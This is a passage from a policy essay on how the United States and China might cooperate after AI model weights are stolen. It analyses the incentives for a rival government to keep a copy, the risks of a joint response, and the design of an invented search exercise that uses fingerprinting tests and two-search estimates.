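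A threat of sanctions could also be used against a government that had stolen weights, but compliance would be much harder to verify because the United States could not confirm that China had deleted every copy. It might get further by demanding a commitment it could check, such as a promise that no Chinese company would sell a model built from the stolen one. Fingerprinting tests could detect a breach of that promise, but not private use by an intelligence agency.

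A general promise not to steal would not be worth much either. Lohn remembers that around the time of a 2015 meeting between Presidents Obama and Xi, Americans hoped China might give up hacking for commercial gain. He now hears much less of that optimism.

### The incentive to keep a copy

Cooperation looks much more promising when the thief is an outsider, because both governments want the thief stopped. But a government that finds the weights can stop the thief, delete the thief's copy and still keep one for itself.

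Imagine that a criminal group has hidden an American model in a Chinese data centre, and that Chinese police find it. Stopping the group is worth B to China. Continued cooperation with the United States is worth F, a secret copy of the model is worth G, and q is the chance that the United States finds out about the copy and ends the cooperation. China's expected gains are then:

- **Delete the model:** B + F
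- **Keep a copy:** B + G + (1 − q)F

China does better by keeping a copy of the model unless qF is greater than G. It gets B, the full benefit of stopping the criminals, whether or not it keeps a copy, so B appears in both lines and cancels out. Helping to stop the criminals therefore doesn't remove the temptation to keep a copy. Even if China feared them as much as the United States did, it would have no stronger reason to delete the model.

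Suppose, to use invented numbers, that F is 40 and G is 10. Deleting the weights is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 25 percent. If a nuclear state finds a few kilograms of stolen uranium, G might be only 0.5 because the state already has plenty, so a chance of discovery just above 1 percent is enough to make returning the uranium worthwhile. The owner would also notice if the uranium never came back, but it couldn't tell whether a rival had kept a copy of the weights.

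The result is sensitive to F. If a quarrel over trade or Taiwan reduced F from 40 to 12, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 83 percent. If F fell below 10, even certain discovery would not deter the rival. In a good year, the rival might honestly delete the model, or it might keep the model and first use it in a bad year. Sanctions would help by adding to what the rival loses if the victim finds out. A penalty worth 20 on top of the original F of 40 would lower the threshold from 25 percent to about 17 percent.

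False accusations weaken the rival's incentive to be honest. Suppose the victim would wrongly conclude 10 percent of the time that an honest rival had kept a copy, and would end the cooperation then too. The chance of discovering a real copy would then have to exceed 35 percent instead of 25. In general, the chance of discovery has to exceed the chance of a false accusation by more than G divided by F. After the accusations of 2026, Chinese officials might put the chance of a false one well above 10 percent.

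G depends mostly on how far ahead the stolen model is. A country whose models are nearly as good gains little from a copy, so the country that is behind is more tempted to keep one than the leader is. Lohn put the gap between American and Chinese models at about half a year, while a Stanford report that O'Brien cites called it "effectively closed". If the gap is closing, each side will have less reason to keep the other's general-purpose models. That may not apply to a model with an unusual ability. For example, the United States would surely be tempted to keep a Chinese model built for hacking.

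An owner could try to lower G by making the rival afraid to use the copy. Lohn says that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product, and the September advisory recommends secretly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A Chinese agency holding a stolen American model might reasonably wonder whether it contained something harmful. But the agency would then have the same worry about any test or file the Americans sent to help with the search, which would make cooperation harder.

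The calculation treats a government as one person, which probably makes it too optimistic. The foreign ministry may value cooperation highly, but the police or an intelligence agency will hold the drive. An officer there might copy it without telling the diplomats, and if the copy were discovered years later, someone else would have to deal with the consequences.

### Other ways a joint response can do harm

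#### What a request gives away

A rival that receives a request for help learns that the theft happened and, if the request is urgent, that the model is worth having. With the numbers above, a rival that valued a copy at 5 would delete it if the chance of discovery were above 12.5 percent. If an alarmed call from Washington convinced the rival that the copy was worth 20, it would delete it only if the chance were above 50 percent. Anthropic already limits what it says publicly about its security, to make attacks harder. It probably wouldn't want its government to describe a successful attack to Beijing, particularly while American officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching networks at the CIA and FBI.

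The victim could send the same short notice for every stolen model, important or not, so that the notice revealed little. But then the rival would not know which cases deserved its best investigators. And if the model could help design a pathogen, the victim would have to say so for the rival to prepare.

#### False reports

A government could also invent a theft, or exaggerate a weak suspicion, to look inside a rival's data centres. A search for a large model could reveal how many advanced chips a company has and which customers use them. In China it might also turn up some of the smuggled American chips that Lohn describes. Beijing would have a strong reason to refuse even if it had nothing to do with the theft. Its commerce ministry already calls the fight against distillation a pretext for industrial monopoly, so it would probably see a search request the same way.

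The host country could do the searching itself and report only what it finds. That keeps foreign inspectors out of its data centres, but it also leaves its officers alone with the stolen model, which they could copy. If foreign inspectors come along, they can watch for copying, but they also see the data centre. Somebody has to do the search, so I know of no way to avoid this trade-off entirely.

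#### Weaker prevention

Finally, developers may spend less on preventing theft if they expect governments to deal with the consequences. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 percent chance of being stolen and that a joint response would reduce the harm by 30 percent. If developers then spend less and the chance of theft rises to 15 percent, the expected harm is 5 percent higher than with no joint response. The response reduces expected harm only if the chance of theft stays below about 14.3 percent.

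There is no evidence that developers would relax this much, and they would still lose customers and money after a theft. But much of the harm would fall on other people, so developers' own losses may not be enough to make them careful. Lohn wants Congress to demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before giving them public support. That is better than refusing to help a careless developer after a theft, because refusing would mostly hurt the people the thief attacks.

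### What the remedies leave unsolved

#### Only third-party thieves

The two governments could agree to help each other only when the thief is a third party. Neither would have to investigate itself, and diplomats could probably accept the rule. But the victim often does not know who the thief is in the first few days, when help is most useful. A government can also work through criminals or private companies. The six companies in the September advisory, for example, would be hard to classify, because the agencies say the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing but do not say it ordered them to do it.

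A workable version might offer modest help, such as preserving server records, before anyone has identified the thief, and more once the evidence points to an outsider. This would not stop a rival from keeping a copy of what it finds, which could happen even when the thief is clearly an outsider.

#### A neutral go-between

A third country or a trusted organisation could receive both sides' evidence and decide whether a suspect model matches the stolen one. Neither rival would then have to show its secrets to the other, and the go-between could reject requests that seemed meant to gather intelligence.

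If the go-between also held the weights, though, it would face the same temptation as the rivals to keep a copy. A country with no leading model of its own might value a copy at 30, and with F at 40 it would delete the copy only if the chance of discovery were above 75 percent. State hackers would also have a new target, perhaps with weaker security than the developer's. These dangers are much smaller if the go-between sees only test results, because it would then have little worth stealing. But it would have to trust whoever ran the tests, and it could not enter a data centre without the host government's permission.

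#### Deleting the copy unexamined

The host could delete the suspect model before either government examines it, and officials from both countries could watch. Police would then not have to hold a working copy for months as evidence.

Observers sent to watch the host delete the file could not know what the host had done with it before they arrived. Deletion would also destroy evidence about how the thief had changed the model, and if the suspicion was wrong, an innocent company might lose its own work. The host could first record the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, which would show the owner whether it was an exact copy. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so a thief could easily defeat this check. A fingerprinting test would be more useful, but somebody would have to run it before the deletion, which means examining the model after all.

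#### Sharing only fingerprints

The owner could instead send the rival only a fingerprinting test. The rival would run the test on suspect models in its own territory and report any match. This seems the best place to start, because it requires no new copy of the weights and reveals much less about the model than most other kinds of help.

A test for recognising stolen model weights is also useful to anyone who wants to find and keep them. A dishonest rival could run the test, find the weights and report no match. The test might also leak to the thief, who could modify the weights to avoid detection. The owner could reduce this risk by holding some tests back.

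Having officers from both countries present when the police seize the drive would partly solve this, since the host would have no time alone with it. But the host could have found the model a week earlier, copied it and then arranged the raid.

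## How could a first exercise on stolen model weights be designed?

A first exercise could start with a test message and build up to two response teams searching for copies of a harmless model. Much of the design can come from the 2011 exercise in Moscow, which showed where American and Russian cooperation would slow down. Planners can also use guidance on emergency exercises, such as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's handbook, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). The handbook is meant for American authorities, businesses and volunteer groups, which generally want each other to succeed. Rivals may not, so some of its advice needs changing.

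### Rules for the design

The thief should be a fictional criminal group with no tie to either government. The Moscow organisers used smugglers, which let both teams talk about procedure without defending their own side. If the script had a Chinese agency stealing an American model, the participants would probably spend the day arguing about guilt. However, using a criminal group limits the exercise to the kind of theft on which rivals can most easily cooperate. Experts from both countries should write the script, as they did for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so that neither team can dismiss it as the other's invention.

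Each team should meet alone before the two meet together. A team that hears its rival's answer first may adjust its own, and officials will admit a weakness more readily to colleagues than to rivals. In Moscow the organisers also had one facilitator from each country and provided all the information in both languages. FEMA advises reminding participants in a tabletop exercise that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment". Organisers can promise rivals such an environment but can't guarantee it, because either side's intelligence service may read the notes. Participants should therefore be free to answer "we would not tell you that", which shows the other side what information would be withheld in a real theft.

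The case for holding the exercise on neutral ground is weaker, since the Americans spoke frankly in Moscow about their distrust of Russian data. Location matters more for a technical search, because visitors would have to bring their tests into a country whose intelligence services might want to copy them. Shoker and colleagues suggest that international bodies could host AI exercises, and mention NATO's cyber defence centre and UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. China would hardly see NATO as neutral, so UNIDIR seems the better choice.

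Each government should receive help equal to what it gives. Since one side may have no sample to trade, the two should agree in advance on which kinds of help count as equal. For example, one could provide a test for recognising the model, and the other could search server records in return.

Each side needs named contact points with deputies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommended that both countries appoint nuclear forensics coordinators, and a stolen model would require at least a technician, a lawyer and a diplomat. Wasil and colleagues want emergency plans to include contact details for AI companies, computing providers and security officials. UNIDIR (2023) warns that contact details go out of date, so these lists need updating. Too many channels can also cause confusion, a concern that Vanuatu's delegate raises in a United Nations transcript about the UN's directory of cyber contacts,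 the round-the-clock network under its cybercrime convention and the older links between national response teams. The two governments should therefore agree on which number to call first about a stolen model.

They should also agree on when to tell their leaders, based on facts that officials will have in the first few hours. One Russian in Moscow suggested using the enrichment level, but officials wouldn't know that so soon. For weights, the rule could be to tell leaders if somebody has probably copied the whole file and the model was already on an agreed list of dangerous ones. A written rule might also make officials more willing to pass on bad news, because an official who is following a rule has less to fear. Shoker and colleagues relay one researcher's explanation that China refused to take an American call in 2023 because Chinese officials try to avoid being blamed for a mistake and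 being the one who reports the message to their leaders.

Finally, both sides should write a review. FEMA expects one after every type of exercise, along with a plan for improvement. According to FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020), the corrective actions should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. For example, the plan could say "By 1 March, each government will name a duty officer who can ask cloud companies to preserve records, and the other will call to check" rather than "Improve communication." Rivals would probably need a joint review and a private one each, because neither will list all its weaknesses for the other.

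### From a test message to live cooperation

FEMA recommends a series of increasingly complex exercises that build on one another, with known gaps fixed before testing anything they affect. The UN's directory of cyber contacts developed in this way. Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, recounts that early proposals for test messages and simulations won little support from states, but gained more once supporters presented them as ways to make the directory work. The UN launched the directory in May 2024, when 92 states had named a contact. In June it emailed the contacts and asked them to confirm receipt within 24 hours, and in March 2025 it held the first simulation. More than 120 countries had joined by October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025).

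This is encouraging because the UN's members include many rivals, although answering an email commits a government to very little. It also suggests presenting a joint US-Chinese exercise as a way to get the two countries' promised incident channel working, rather than as a new project that each government would have to approve separately.

**A test message** shows whether anyone is reading the channel and how quickly they answer. The UN's 24 hours for a reply would be too slow for a theft of weights. The two sides should send messages without notice, including at night and on public holidays. They could move on once three messages in a row each get a reply within an hour from someone who knows which colleague handles stolen models. Even then, either side might still not answer during a dispute.

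**A tabletop exercise** shows who has authority, what the law allows and what each side would refuse to share. Before moving on, each government should be able to state in writing who can ask a cloud company to preserve records, which fingerprinting tests it would accept and when it would tell its leader. There is little point in searching for a stolen model together if the governments can't agree on a test even for a harmless one.

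A technical search for planted copies shows whether the tests work and whether each side believes the other's results. FEMA notes that a progressive programme need not be linear, and scientists could reasonably run this search while diplomats are still arguing about the channel. The search should lead to live cooperation only if the teams find most of the copies, accuse few innocent users and accept the same finding.

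**Live cooperation between response teams** reveals delays that a discussion would miss, such as waiting for a lawyer to wake up or for a cloud company to get the signed order it wants. In what FEMA calls a functional exercise, staff work in real time but usually only simulate moving people and equipment. In a full-scale exercise, they really move them. Rivals should begin with a functional exercise. A full-scale one would be worth the expense and exposure only if the functional exercise showed that officials on both sides can use their powers in time.

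### A worked example with twelve copies

The following exercise and its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has run it. It combines a technical search with the decisions of a tabletop exercise.

In the exercise scenario, a criminal group steals a model with 30 billion parameters from an American developer. The model's weights are already public, so nobody gains by keeping a copy. The organisers first train the model a little further on their own data to make an exercise version that differs slightly from the public one. They then rent 60 machines in six countries, including the United States and China, and put the exercise version on 12, the ordinary public version on 18 and unrelated models on the other 30.

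The cloud companies agree to all this beforehand. Both teams may search in all six countries, but only on these 60 machines, so no real customer is affected. They receive the records a cloud company would normally have and can question the models. A control group with members from both countries plays the thieves, and only this group knows where the 12 copies are.

The 18 public copies represent innocent users' models. A fingerprinting test that recognises any model built on the same base would flag them along with the 12 "stolen" ones, so 18 of its 30 matches would be wrong. The teams therefore need a test that can tell the two groups apart, perhaps one based on the order of the organisers' training examples. This makes identification harder than it would be for a stolen secret model, which would have no public version. But searching 60 machines is far easier than searching the world's data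 centres, so success would be only weak evidence that the teams could handle a real case.

**Hour 0.** The developer's security staff discover that someone has copied the file to an outside server. A 60-gigabyte file takes only eight minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line, so they are too late to stop the transfer. They have to decide whether to report the theft before they know who did it. Under the agreed rule, a probable copy is enough to trigger a report, so they tell the US government, which has six hours to warn China.

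At hour 6, the Chinese duty officer has received the warning and has to decide whether to act on a claim he can't check. He should ask the cloud companies to preserve their records, because this takes little effort and reveals nothing to the Americans. The Americans have to choose which fingerprinting tests to share. They send one and hold back two in case the thieves learn of the first.

**At hour 24,** the Chinese team finds a match on a machine in a third country. Disconnecting it would stop one copy but warn the thieves, and the control group has orders to move the other copies if any machine goes offline. The teams agree to watch the machine until day 3 and disconnect it earlier only if the thieves start an attack. The control group then leaks the theft to a mock news site, and the teams must agree on a statement that doesn't reveal they have found anything.

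**Day 3.** Each team gives the evaluators a sealed list of suspect machines before it sees the other's. The American list has nine machines and the Chinese list has seven, with four on both. Each team then runs its own test on the eight machines that only one team named, much as two laboratories would each measure both uranium samples. They find that one machine on each list runs the ordinary public version. The teams now agree on ten copies and arrange for all the hosts to disconnect them at the same minute.

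In **week 2**, further searching finds nothing, and the teams have to decide whether to stop and what to sign. They can't truthfully say they have recovered the model, so they sign a statement that they have found 10 copies and that about two probably remain. The control group then reveals the locations of all 12, and both sides begin their reviews.

| Time | What the Chinese side learns | What the American side learns | What they withhold |
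|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Nothing yet | That someone copied its developer's model | The Americans withhold everything for up to six hours |
| Hour 6 | That a listed model is missing, its size and one test for recognising it | That China will preserve records | How the thieves got in and two more tests (US); who rents the machines (China) |
| Hour 24 | What the model could do in an attack | Where the first match is | Intelligence about the thieves (US); how the team found the machine (China) |
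| Day 3 | The American list and test results | The Chinese list and test results | Search methods and customers' names (both) |
| Week 2 | Which copies the Americans missed and how long they took | The same about the Chinese team | Weaknesses kept for the private reviews (both) |

The American team gives away more on the first day because its developer is the victim. The Chinese team might reasonably think it has the better deal, and the Americans might refuse to play again. A second round with a Chinese developer as the victim would even this out.

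### Measuring success

The organisers should set a target for each of four measures before the exercise begins, so that neither side can choose a flattering standard afterwards.

- **Time to first warning.** The clock starts when the developer's staff first have evidence of the theft and stops when the other government receives the notice.
- **Wrong identifications.** In the example, the teams named 12 different machines, and two of them were innocent.
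- **Copies found.** The teams found ten of the 12.
- **Time until both sides accept the same finding.** The clock starts when the teams exchange lists and stops when both sign.

Evaluators can find the reason for a delay by rebuilding the order of events from messages and computer records, which FEMA calls event reconstruction. Suppose the warning takes nine hours and the developer's lawyers hold it for seven. A faster line between Washington and Beijing could save two hours at most, so a rule about when the company has to report would be a better remedy.

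The number of copies found means little without the number of wrong identifications. A team that named all 60 machines would find all 12 copies, but it would also accuse 48 innocent users. In a real case, some of those users might be hospitals or businesses that would lose their service.

The time to an accepted finding is probably the most informative measure for rivals, because it depends on whether each side believes the other. One government working alone could do well on the other three measures. Georgia and Russia never reached an accepted finding on the uranium from Tbilisi. The organisers should watch for a team that signs quickly out of politeness, perhaps by having each team privately record its confidence before signing.

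### What two independent searches add

When a search turns up nothing new, the searchers still don't know how many copies they have missed. They can estimate the number by comparing two independent searches, which is why the teams in the example seal their lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

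After corrections, the American team has found 8 copies and the Chinese team 6, with 4 on both lists. The Americans have therefore found 4 of the 6 copies on the Chinese list, or two thirds. If they have also found two thirds of all the copies, then their 8 are two thirds of 12. In general, if the teams find *a* and *b* copies and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is:

N = (a × b) ÷ m = (8 × 6) ÷ 4 = 12

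Together they have found 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different copies, so about two remain.

The estimate depends on four assumptions:

1. The number of copies stays the same during the search.
2. Neither team's finds influence the other's.
3. Within each search, every copy is equally easy to find.
4. The teams identify copies correctly and can tell when they have found the same one.

If the teams share tips, the estimate will be too low because they will find more of the same copies. It would have been too high if they had left the two innocent machines on their lists, since they would have calculated 9 × 7 ÷ 4, or about 16.

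The third assumption is the most likely to fail, because thieves hide some copies better than others. Suppose there are 20 copies, and each team has a 90 percent chance of finding each of ten careless ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of ten well-hidden ones. On average, each team finds ten copies and about eight appear on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 12. Together the teams have found nearly 12, so they would conclude that almost none are left, but about eight remain. The well-hidden copies hardly affect the estimate because they rarely appear on either list, and a copy that neither team could find, such as one on a drive in a locked drawer, would not affect it at all.

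Small numbers add more uncertainty. Even if every copy were equally easy to find and the true total were 20, two searches that found 8 and 6 copies would share at least 4 about 14 percent of the time. The teams should therefore treat "about two" as the most likely answer if the assumptions hold, and use it only as a reason to keep looking.

The method would be harder to use after a real theft. If American investigators searched only American data centres and Chinese investigators only Chinese ones, they would have no finds in common, and the formula would divide by zero. Each country could instead run two separate searches of its own territory, but the other country would have to trust both lists. An exercise would at least show how far off the estimate tends to be, because the organisers know the true number.

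### If the rivals are two companies

A government agency could host the same exercise for two American developers. CISA has already brought competing companies together for tabletop exercises, so this version would be easier to arrange. One company plays the victim and the other helps with the search, and they swap roles in the second round.

If all 60 machines are in the United States, the companies need no translators, and no foreign government has to approve a search. They don't need a president's permission to share a test, and a court can order both of them to preserve evidence or delete a file. Both companies can also search the same machines, which makes the estimate from two searches more practical. They need a threshold for telling their chief executives and the authorities, rather than national leaders.

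Other obstacles remain. A company may not want to tell a competitor about a breach that the competitor could mention to customers. The most convincing fingerprinting tests may reveal something about how the company trained its model. Cloud companies still have to protect their customers' privacy. Lawyers may worry about antitrust rules if the discussion strays from security to business plans. Whoever helps recover a stolen model could also learn from it.

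The organisers could put three of the 12 copies abroad in a later round. The companies would then need help from foreign hosts and perhaps foreign police, and the results would show how much their earlier success had depended on working under one legal system.

### The model nobody wants to keep

This kind of exercise cannot test how a rival would behave if the stolen model were worth keeping. The teams in the example can safely hand over and delete every copy because anyone can download the public version. Using a valuable secret model would be more realistic, but it would also give the rival a chance to steal it. Offering points or prizes for hiding a copy would not solve this problem, because an official who plays fair when only points are at stake may behave differently when an intelligence agency wants the model.

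An exercise can, however, measure how easily one side catches the other cheating, which affects whether keeping a copy is worth the risk. Both governments could agree that in some rounds the control group will secretly tell one team to keep a copy. If the other side discovers it in two rounds out of ten, the chance of discovery is roughly 20 percent, though ten rounds are too few for a precise figure. The real chance would probably be lower, because a team in an exercise has to hide its copy for only two weeks, while an intelligence agency could keep one unused for years.
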